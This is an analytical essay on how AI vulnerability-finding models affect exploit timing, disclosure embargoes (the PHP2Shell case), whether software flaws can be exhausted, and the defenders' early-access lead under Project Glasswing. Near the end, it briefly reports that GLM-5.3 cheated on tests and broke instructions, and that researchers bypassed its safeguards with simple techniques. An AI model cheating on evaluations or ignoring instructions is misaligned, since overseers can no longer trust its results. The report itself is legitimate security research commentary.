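Mandiant's figures suggest that attackers have become much faster. In 2018 and 2019, by its count, the first known attack on a flaw came a mean of 63 days after the fix. The mean fell to 5 days in 2023, and Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that the attack came, on average, a week before the fix. Most of this fall happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused most of it.

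Other measures have hardly changed. For flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, with no trend. VulnCheck, using its own data, also finds that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure is flat. Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

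Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws in each of two years, with these delays from the fix to the first attack:

| Flaws counted | Delays in days | Mean | Median | Attacked before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −2, 3, 4, 10, 300 | 63 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Second year | −60, 1, 4, 8, 12 | −7 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Second year, with three more zero-days | −60, −15, −10, −5, 1, 4, 8, 12 | −8 | −2 | 4 of 8 |

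The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in the first year to −7 in the second (a negative figure means the attack came before the flaw was published). The median was four days in both years, so a newspaper could report either a steep fall or no change. The mean fell almost entirely because the first year included one very slow attack and the second included one very early one.

In the last row, better monitoring lets investigators notice three zero-day attacks they would previously have missed. The median falls too, and half the flaws seem to have been attacked before a fix existed, although attackers have not become faster. A change in which flaws the data include can therefore look like a change in attackers' speed.

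Mandiant's figure is a mean measured from the fix, while Lbath's is a median measured from the CVE record, and the two cover different flaws. Mandiant's −7 days doesn't show that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its fix.

The KEV medians also have weaknesses. The 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3 and before the months with the most disclosures. CISA also takes time to gather the evidence it needs before listing a flaw, and this delay could hide much of the change if attackers had cut their own delay from two days to two hours. The figures are good evidence against a large slowdown or speed-up before the summer, but they provide little evidence about this autumn.

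The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock needs the same checks before anyone reads a trend in attackers' speed from it: which flaws it includes, what starts the clock, and whether it reports a mean or a median. A running scoreboard also misses slow attacks on recent flaws, because a flaw disclosed this October can't yet have had its first attack 300 days later. Following the flaws from the table's first year for only 30 days would have given a mean of about 4 days instead of 63. A falling line is evidence of faster attacks only if the scoreboard follows every year's flaws for the same length of time, as Lbath and colleagues did with their 90-day limit.

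They offer two explanations for why recorded attacks have not followed the demonstrations. The first is that defenders may have absorbed the extra flaws at an unchanged pace. The second is that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records aren't enough to tell which is right. The print-server campaign makes the second explanation at least partly plausible, because a catalogue that lists each flaw once would show the campaign as two entries whether it hit four organisations or 395.

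### PHP2Shell

In October, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested how well secrecy works when several people can find the same flaw. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Three parties reported the same flaw to PHP's developers within six weeks, while it was under embargo, meaning everyone who knew was supposed to stay silent until the fix was out.

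The embargo was due to end on 21 October at 14:00 UTC. The earliest known attempt came on 17 October, when somebody using a commercial anonymity service tried the exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers, according to Amazon's account, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon couldn't determine how the attacker had learned of the flaw. It may have leaked from someone who knew about it, but three parties had reported it in six weeks, so the attacker could also have found it independently.

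Technical details leaked before the release, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). Amazon found several different exploits on the day of the release, the earliest at around 02:00, 12 hours before the fix. By 08:00 it had recorded more attempts, varied enough to suggest several attackers. Website owners now knew they were in danger but had no fix to install. Volunteers circulated settings that might reduce the risk, but a PHP developer replied that only upgrading would help. Some websites shut down temporarily.

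PHP released the fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5 on schedule. The same day, Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) that several other security companies had also seen exploitation attempts before the release. A day later, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), Arghire described "mass activity" after the release and warned that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

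However, on 26 October SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. The two reports are compatible if one describes attempts and the other describes successful break-ins. By the evening of the release, Recorded Future could not establish how many attacks had worked. The cloud security company Wiz, which Tsai also quotes, saw only a limited number of attempts. It knew of no public exploit that worked against arbitrary websites, though some of its partners had private exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

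The first confirmed successful attack was on a decoy server run by a researcher at Perplexity, whose report is dated 24 October. The next day, the security company Dream found traces of an attack in which the attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers, apparently Chinese and using AI, had combined the PHP exploit with one for the operating system's kernel. The flaws did real harm, but far less than the early warnings had suggested.

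The damage was probably limited because the exploit was unreliable on real websites. According to a summary in Tsai's post, the computer scientist Steve Bagley explains that an attacker has to reach the same slot on the server repeatedly, which is feasible on a quiet test machine but difficult on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. If so, defenders were lucky that the flaw was hard to exploit, and the embargo did little to limit the damage.

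In this case, the time to exploit also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. It was −4 days if the first attempt counts, and +3 days if only a confirmed success does.

PHP still had serious flaws after the emergency ended. In *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported another on 26 October that would not get an emergency fix.

Much less is known about the Java flaw that made headlines in November. Shah judged it largely impractical for mass attacks, but that judgment doesn't measure how many attacks occurred, so the flaw doesn't yet support either side of the argument about speed.

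### Should flaws stay secret for less time?

Several projects have already changed their rules to reduce secrecy. Linux's developers now want bugs found with a language model treated as public. If other people's models can find such a bug, an embargo mainly keeps it from the people who could help to fix it. This year, GNOME introduced a 30-day disclosure deadline and curl introduced a public tracker for lesser flaws.

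PHP2Shell supports this approach. While the developers kept the flaw secret, at least three outside parties knew about it and someone was already trying to use it. An earlier announcement would have let website owners watch for attacks or take vulnerable services offline. The risk of an embargo depends on how often others find the same flaw. At the older estimate of 5.7% a year, shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that a second party finds the flaw during it by only about 1 percentage point. If AI has made rediscovery ten times more common, the reduction is about 9 points.

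The strongest reason for caution is that publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker at once, while rediscovery reveals it to only one. If AI can write an exploit within hours, publishing a flaw before a fix exists could be much worse than keeping it secret for longer. Vendors take a median of around 100 days to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, so a 30-day deadline would expose most of those flaws before they were fixed unless vendors became much faster. Even curl needed 29 days to fix its High-severity flaw. A deadline may encourage vendors to hurry, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to work on fixes, and a hurried fix is more likely to be incomplete.

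Ament and colleagues recommend more secrecy at a different point. They want developers to keep a fix's code private until they are ready to release it, move fixes from test versions to the public version faster, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. A reader commenting on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) mentions similar proposals for open-source projects, including private development and continuous releases. Another proposal is "virtual patching", in which a network provider blocks attacks before they reach a website that hasn't installed the fix.

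These proposals are compatible with shorter embargoes. A long embargo gives the maintainer time to write the fix. The wait between a fix appearing in public code and its release doesn't benefit users, and it gives attackers time to study the change. Mozilla has moved its small updates from roughly monthly to weekly, and Chrome also releases weekly. But a fix that enters the public code just after one release still waits nearly a week for the next, and GLM 5.3 needed two days at most.

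Private fixes would close that gap, but fewer people could review them, and outside distributors would have less time to prepare their own packages. The protection would also end on release day, since Mythos Preview could work out Windows flaws from the finished programs. Private fixes would be especially awkward for Linux, because its developers work in public and their rules forbid them to warn some users before others. Lbath and colleagues list releasing fixes before their code becomes public as an unsolved problem.

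## Will the supply of flaws run out?

Slow repair and installation would matter less if searchers eventually ran out of flaws to find. Long before AI was used to find flaws, experts were arguing about whether that could happen. The question had practical importance in 2014 because the US government had to decide whether to keep the zero-days its hackers found or get them fixed.

### Sparse or dense

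*Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014) argued that the right choice between the two depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, fixing one stops any rival who also knows about it from using it, and defenders can hope to fix most of the rest. If they are plentiful, as Schneier suspected, two countries searching the same software will mostly find different ones, so the fixes one country makes will do little to reduce the other's stockpile.

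The security analyst Dan Geer (2014) argued in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech at the Black Hat conference, that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. He wanted the government to buy up the world's vulnerabilities and have them fixed, which makes sense only if there are few enough to buy.

Suppose attackers know of 10 flaws in a program, and defenders find and fix 40, with both groups finding flaws at random. If the program started with 50 flaws, an average of two of the attackers' 10 remain unfixed. If it started with 5,000, an average of 9.9 remain, so the defenders' work has barely affected the attackers.

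But whether flaws are dense also depends on how fast people can find and fix them. Dealing with six thousand flaws in one program would have been hopeless in 2014. A single OpenAI run over the Linux kernel validated 948, so finding six thousand now looks more like a large project. However, a better tool also reveals flaws that nobody had counted, so the estimated total can grow faster than the number of fixes.

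### What happened before AI

Lbath and colleagues call depletion an open question and cite two older studies that reached different answers. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) examined the discovery dates of known flaws in the operating systems Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If searchers were using up a limited stock, discoveries in each system should have become rarer as it aged. Rescorla found no clear decline, although the data were too noisy to rule out a slow one.

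Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a different result in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by separating old code from new. They followed OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years and traced each flaw to the version that introduced it. About 62% of the reported flaws had been there since the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but slowly, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

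Even this decline doesn't show that OpenBSD was nearly clean. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), the developer Niels Provos recounts adding code for recovering lost data to OpenBSD in November 1998. Mythos Preview later found the 27-year-old crash in that code. The flaw was in OpenBSD for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but no one auditing the system noticed it. The number of reports can fall because searchers have already found the flaws their methods can detect, even if many others remain that a better method could find.

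### When each flaw costs more than the last

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how much harder it becomes to find new flaws by fuzzing, or running programs on random inputs. They tested two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but each additional flaw found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. In their example, each extra flaw found within 24 hours might require twice as many machines. A fuzzer soon finds the flaws that one random input in a million triggers, but takes far longer to find those that only one in a billion triggers.

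If the price of AI stayed constant, flaws would seem to run out, because a company with a fixed budget would find fewer every month and eventually stop looking. But the price of AI may also fall exponentially, which can cancel out the increasing difficulty of finding flaws.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose each flaw takes 1% more searching than the one before, and a company spends the same amount every month, enough to find 100 flaws a month at the start. If the price of searching halves every h months, the company's finds settle at

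ln 2 / (h × ln 1.01) ≈ 70 / h

flaws a month.

| Months after the start | Finds a month, constant price | Price halves every 12 months | Price halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 14.9 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 11.6 |

In all three cases, most of the surge is over within a year. If prices stay constant, the number of flaws found each month then falls towards zero. If prices fall, it levels off at about 6 or 12. A larger budget doesn't raise that final rate; doubling the budget only adds about 70 flaws to the total.

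Even if the flow of new flaws stays steady, searching can make the software more expensive to attack. When the price of searching halves every year, each new flaw eventually costs about 17 times as much to find as the flaws at the start, and attackers with the same tools would have to pay roughly the same to find one the company has missed. But if the company stops searching, the attackers' cost halves every year, so searching becomes a permanent expense.

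The calculation assumes that a rule for random testing also holds for an AI that reads code, that there is always another flaw slightly harder to find, and that prices keep falling. The 1% is an invented figure, and with the doubling in Böhme and Falk's example, the flow would be only one new flaw each time the price halved. Human checking doesn't get cheaper at the same rate, so once it makes up most of the cost, the number of confirmed flaws would start to fall again. A new model might also make thousands of difficult flaws easy to find at once, which would produce another surge.

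### The case for exhaustion

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150 in April, makes the boldest claim for the defenders. It ends by calling the defects "finite" and predicting that defenders can finally find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

The argument is that attackers will lose an advantage if a model can cheaply find every flaw that an expert can. Until recently, automatic tools missed some flaws that an expert could find by reading the code for months. An attacker needs only one such flaw, so months of work on one part of the browser can be worthwhile, but a defender would have to do the same work on every part. Mozilla reports finding no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.

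Mozilla also reports no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover flaws that are beyond human understanding, because developers build Firefox in modules that people can reason about.

The code is finite, so the number of defects in it surely is too, but it is much harder to know whether a search has found most of them. Mozilla could judge only the flaws that Mythos had already reported, so the lack of any superhuman discovery among them is weak evidence about what a better model would find. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and two versions later Mythos led to 271. Unless developers had just added most of those 271 flaws, the earlier search had found less than a tenth of what was there. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) calls 271 "an extraordinary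 number", and it looks more like Schneier's case where flaws are plentiful than the one where they are sparse.

Firefox was not free of flaws afterwards either. Epoch AI's attacks on the browser this autumn relied partly on an unpublished flaw, though developers could have introduced it after April.

The Linux kernel offers a more recent sign of progress in BPF, the part that lets people run small programs inside the kernel after an automatic safety check. On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, had said fixes were now coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds thought this "sounds lovely if true" and saw it as a sign that things might be starting to improve, but said that most other areas hadn't reached that point.

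The press made this sound more definite. Slashdot's headline asked whether the flood had "peaked", a word Torvalds did not use in his message. He said that AI was behind much of the activity in that version of the kernel, but not that it had written the BPF fixes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) also notes this omission.

If Starovoitov is right, BPF's backlog is shrinking. That could happen because maintainers are working faster, even if reports are still rising, so it isn't yet evidence that BPF's latent flaws are running out. Starovoitov alone contributed 40 changes to that test version, about a dozen of them tests. If new reports fell while people searched as hard as before, that would be evidence of depletion.

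Three weeks later, when test versions should have been getting smaller ahead of the release, González (2026) described another avalanche of fixes in *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*. This is also ambiguous, because maintainers merge a lot of fixes both when many new reports are arriving and when they are clearing a backlog.

The more persuasive evidence that the supply will run out is that searchers keep finding the same flaws, as they did in PHP and with about a third of the flaws in OpenAI's Linux run. If the supply were practically unlimited, searchers choosing at random would rarely find the same ones. But searchers using similar models don't choose at random, so they could often find the same easiest flaws and still leave many others undiscovered.

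### The case against

Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, points out that nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so a team that tries to fix its way back to normal can't tell how many are left. Gaynor would use each discovery to work out what allowed the mistake, then change the software so that nobody can make that kind of mistake again.

Gaynor once helped a team whose program, a few hundred thousand lines long, built its database queries by pasting in text from users. A user could type a fragment of the query language and change what the database did, a flaw called SQL injection. Practically every query in the program had this flaw. The developers wrote a single function that kept users' text separate from the command, rather than examining the queries one at a time. They moved every query to this function, many of them by automatic search and replace. An automatic check then rejected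 any new code that queried the database in another way. The team eliminated thousands of flaws in a week or two, and the flaws did not return.

This removes existing flaws without anyone having to find them first, and it reduces the number that developers add later. Gaynor therefore argues that fixing flaws one by one is a poor way to exhaust the supply, not quite that the supply is endless. By Gaynor's count, systematic changes could prevent six of the ten leading causes of the known exploited vulnerabilities of 2025, including the top three.

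The remedy works better for some programs than for others. In a post shortly before *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities that the curl team had confirmed so far in 2026. Only 14 came from mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. The other 67 would have remained even if curl had been completely rewritten in such a language, and many of them involve strange combinations of options that no single rule covers.

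Stenberg (2026) also proposed two ways to check whether a project is running out of bugs in *Approaching zero bugs?*, written in April. The first is the age of newly reported vulnerabilities. If tools can find nearly everything, the old flaws should soon be gone, and new reports should concern only newly written code. The second is the number of bugs fixed, which should drop sharply. Neither measure had begun to fall at curl, and Stenberg concluded that the project wasn't close to zero bugs, while admitting that one project is weak evidence.

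The chart of ages would have been slow to show a change in any case, because it plotted the average for all vulnerabilities ever reported. If 180 old reports had an average age of seven years and the next 20 had an average age of one, the overall average would fall only from 7 to 6.4 years. The average age of each month's new reports would be a better guide. Even that should rise at first, because a successful clean-up uncovers the oldest flaws before few of them are left to find.

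The number of bug fixes is more informative, and it was still high in November. Curl's developers fixed 302 bugs in the 70 days before the version 8.22.0 release, or about four a day. In a little over three weeks this autumn, they fixed just over 200, or about nine a day. The summer figure is low partly because it includes July, when the project refused vulnerability reports, but a project that was running out of bugs shouldn't be fixing about nine a day.

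The worldwide count of CVE records was also still rising in October, but wider use of the tools could explain the rise even if the supply of flaws is small.

### Scanning curl again and again

The most direct way to test whether flaws run out is to search one program repeatedly with different or better models, fixing the flaws each one finds. The work on curl comes close to this.

| Period | AI tools | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
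|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 months to May 2026 | Mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security | Probably a dozen or more | Most of 200–300 fixes |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 1 Low | About 20 |
| November 2026 | OSS-Scanner | 5 Low | 36, and 23 more not yet assessed |

The May result suggested that curl had few flaws left to find. Mythos Preview examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says the curl team accepted one, dismissed three as documented behaviour, and classed the last as an ordinary bug. The model found no memory errors, and its report credited curl's coding rules, such as fixed limits on buffer and number sizes. Stenberg thought new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find because earlier tools had already found the easy ones. But more reports arrived while Stenberg was drafting the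 post, and it says that no end was in sight.

The warning was justified. Curl had published 188 CVE records by then. Version 8.22.0 brought the total to 215, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 more for October. That makes about 50 vulnerabilities in the five months after a leading model found one.

Developers might have introduced a few of these after May, but hardly all of them. A single scan evidently shows only what one model found with one set of instructions, and other people found more by asking different questions. In October Stenberg saw "no end" to the reports and didn't expect them to decrease for several months.

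Nearly all the new flaws were minor, though. Stenberg says curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and that AI models will keep trying them and reporting each small surprise as a vulnerability. So the supply of trivial flaws may never run out, and its size depends partly on what maintainers agree to count. The supply of severe flaws could be much smaller. By mid-October the team had rated only one of the year's flaws High. That is consistent with severe flaws running out, but High ratings were also rare at curl before AI.

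Curl is also an unusual program. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, notes that after the May scan many people described it as one of the most scrutinised code bases anywhere. Stenberg expects any project that has never used an AI scanner to find a great many flaws. Another 50 turned up in curl after a scan that found almost nothing, so one quiet scan of another project is not good evidence that few flaws remain there.

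### Flaws in new code

Even a perfect clean-up of existing code would only bring discoveries down to the rate at which developers add new flaws. AI could raise or lower that rate. Curl's developers use AI tools to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says these tools regularly catch bugs before they enter the program. But AI also makes it easy to write much more code. If developers write three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they add 50% more flaws.

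Two recent projects to recreate curl in Rust show how quickly the amount of code can grow. One cost $8,600, according to its creators, and its AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. The new version should avoid many memory errors, but its other mistakes are new, whereas people have spent 30 years finding curl's. It also lacks the 200 or so bug fixes that curl's developers made in the meantime, and its users depend on its creators to keep copying such fixes across.

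Mozilla also warns, in a footnote to its optimistic post, that if AI does more of the development, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and their bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. This would undermine Mozilla's main reason for thinking that defenders can find and fix every flaw, which is that people can still reason about Firefox. Mozilla therefore wants critical software to stay understandable to people.

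### What would count as depletion

A better test would use one version of a program and change it only to repair flaws, so that new code couldn't hide the trend. Researchers would search it with one model, fix every confirmed flaw, then search again with a stronger model and at least as large a budget. The supply would be running out if the stronger model found very few new severe flaws, in several programs and over repeated runs. Firefox's jump from 22 flaws to 271 is roughly the opposite result, although Mozilla did not hold the code or the effort constant.

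Researchers could also estimate what remains by comparing two independent searches of the same version, much as biologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing some and then catching more. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b, and m are in both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / m.

If two searches find 40 and 50 severe flaws, with 20 in common, the estimated total is about 100. Together they have found 70, so about 30 remain. If they have only two in common, the estimated total is 1,000, of which they have found 88. Similar models tend to notice the same flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the two searches should use methods that differ as much as possible.

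When a search finds no flaws, researchers also need to check that the search was working. They could plant realistic flaws in the program, or restore some old ones that the model can't have read about, and see how many it finds. If the model finds 19 of 20 planted flaws and no others, the program probably has few flaws left, at least of that kind. If it misses half of them, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the program is clean.

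## Does early access to AI give defenders a lasting lead?

Defenders could gain an advantage by searching for flaws first, even if they can't find every one. Suppose a vendor can use a powerful model for six months before attackers have one as good. If the vendor finds and fixes a flaw in that time, and its users install the fix, the flaw will be gone before attackers can look for it with a comparable model. Anthropic relied on this argument in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

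### Who got access

Anthropic first gave access to the model to eleven large partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that it didn't name. They could use it to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source organisations.

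On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them because it estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access and that OpenAI was vetting applicants for its own models in a similar way.

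### Mosk's comparison

Mosk's November study provides the best evidence on what early access achieved. It compares 13 Glasswing organisations (the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could have joined Glasswing later. Many of them make products similar to those of the Glasswing organisations, such as phones and network equipment.

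The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much each group's disclosures changed after April and attributes the gap between the two changes to access. If N is the number of vulnerabilities published in a firm's products in a month, the model is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error.

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects all firms at once. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published about 120% more vulnerabilities than if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend, or about 36 more per firm each month.

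The extra flaws weren't trivial, since high-impact vulnerabilities increased about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as those that a crash can reveal. Most of the extra flaws were probably new finds rather than a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22.

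The vendors' repairs slowed by less than about 13%, if at all, and Linux distributions still took a median of one day to deliver fixes for these firms' flaws. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 High or Critical flaws within weeks, while Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Most of the flaws the partners found were still unpublished, possibly because of a shortage of repair capacity.

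### Weak points in the comparison

Anthropic chose partners that might have adopted AI quickly anyway. Mosk finds no clear divergence between the groups in the months before access, and no effect in a test that sets the launch date a year earlier. However, the Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's public models either. Allowing for a separate change from February, when Opus 4.6 came out, reduces the effect credited to Mythos Preview from 120% to about 63%, so part of the gain may come from good models in general. The two effects are hard to separate because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

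The Chinese firms are also much smaller, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's vulnerabilities. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what anyone can share abroad. If the authorities had begun withholding more flaws after April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. But the number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month.

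A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a smaller effect, about 40%. It covers only April and May, because some of those firms may have joined in June. Oracle, for example, wasn't a launch partner, but its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 a month between June and September, a steeper rise than Microsoft's or Google's. Anthropic didn't name the firms that joined in June, so the data don't show whether Oracle had Mythos Preview or used other tools.

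Before getting access to the model, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards it published 32, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders, most of whom presumably had no access, also rose, from 18 a month to 54. They account for about two-fifths of the total increase in published flaws, and internal finds for about a third.

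Many of these outsiders were newcomers, while established researchers moved to other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding a vulnerability in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Companies without restricted access therefore received some of its benefit, although part of the decline in reports to Glasswing firms may have started in 2025.

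### Did attackers lose anything?

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure started at 1.4% and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms outside China. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

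An increase in published flaws can explain this drop in the share that attackers exploit. Before the launch, the 13 firms published 29 flaws each a month, or about 380 in total, and attackers exploited 6.5 of them, or 1.7%. If the firms publish twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves even though nobody has prevented an attack. Zero-day shares are especially misleading because vendors often learn of a zero-day when someone is already using it, whereas flaws found by scanning are usually not yet in use.

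Mosk acknowledges the dilution and calls the decline suggestive. The numbers are also small. In the main comparison, attackers exploited eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products within three months, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products takes a median of 175 days to appear, so short observation windows miss most of it. The comparison with non-Chinese firms can rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

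The results count against the fear that disclosing so many more flaws would give attackers many new targets. Public exploit code for these firms' flaws increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not visibly increase. If early access is also depriving attackers of zero-days, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It's too early to see that, because these firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers probably prepared many of this year's before April.

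### How long did the lead last?

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By some measures, one had existed since April. Epoch AI mentions the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, restricts risky cyber work on its public models. Defenders lose their lead when attackers can run an equally good model without such restrictions.

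GLM-5.3 came close to ending the defenders' lead. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the release less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. A US government evaluator had given Mythos Preview 57.2% and GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June model, 21.4%. The two Z.ai models share the same base, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, so two months of further training closed most of the gap.

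Anthropic researchers accepted in September 2026 that the lead was over. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the weakness isn't specific to that model. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

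Broader tests suggest a longer lead. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and puts GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview on this index in October or November.

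These tests are limited because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and its July results came before GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but broke instructions in some tests. A model that cheats may be less capable than its scores suggest. The original lead probably lasted about five to seven months. Defenders have since gained newer models, including Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

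### Is that long enough to fix and install?

At the Zero Day Initiative's median of about 100 days from report to fix, a flaw reported on 7 April, when Glasswing started, would have had a fix by mid-July, about six weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Organisations would then have had to apply it. In Cyentia's 2019 figures, they took 37 days to close half of their Microsoft flaws, so about half would have been closed before the weights were due. Closing half of their Oracle flaws took 549 days. A flaw that a new partner reported on 2 June wouldn't have had a fix until about 10 September, after the release.

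To see which delay matters most, suppose attackers can find a flaw G days after defenders report it. The fix takes F days, and half of the remaining machines install it every H days. If G is larger than F, the share of machines still open when attackers catch up is

2^(−(G − F)/H).

| Lead in days (G) | Days to fix (F) | Days for half to install (H) | Still open when attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
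| 150 | 100 | 100 | 71% |
| 210 | 100 | 100 | 47% |
| 150 | 30 | 100 | 44% |
| 150 | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that faster installation can help defenders more than two extra months of lead. This holds even if defenders keep getting better models first. If open-weight models stay five months behind, each better model gives defenders a five-month lead on the flaws it uncovers, but the lead doesn't grow. Software that takes a year to repair and update would therefore still be exposed.

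The formula tends to overstate defenders' lead, because a published fix can reveal the flaw before attackers' models could find it unaided, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. It also assumes that flaws get fixed, but maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects when GLM-5.3 came out.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

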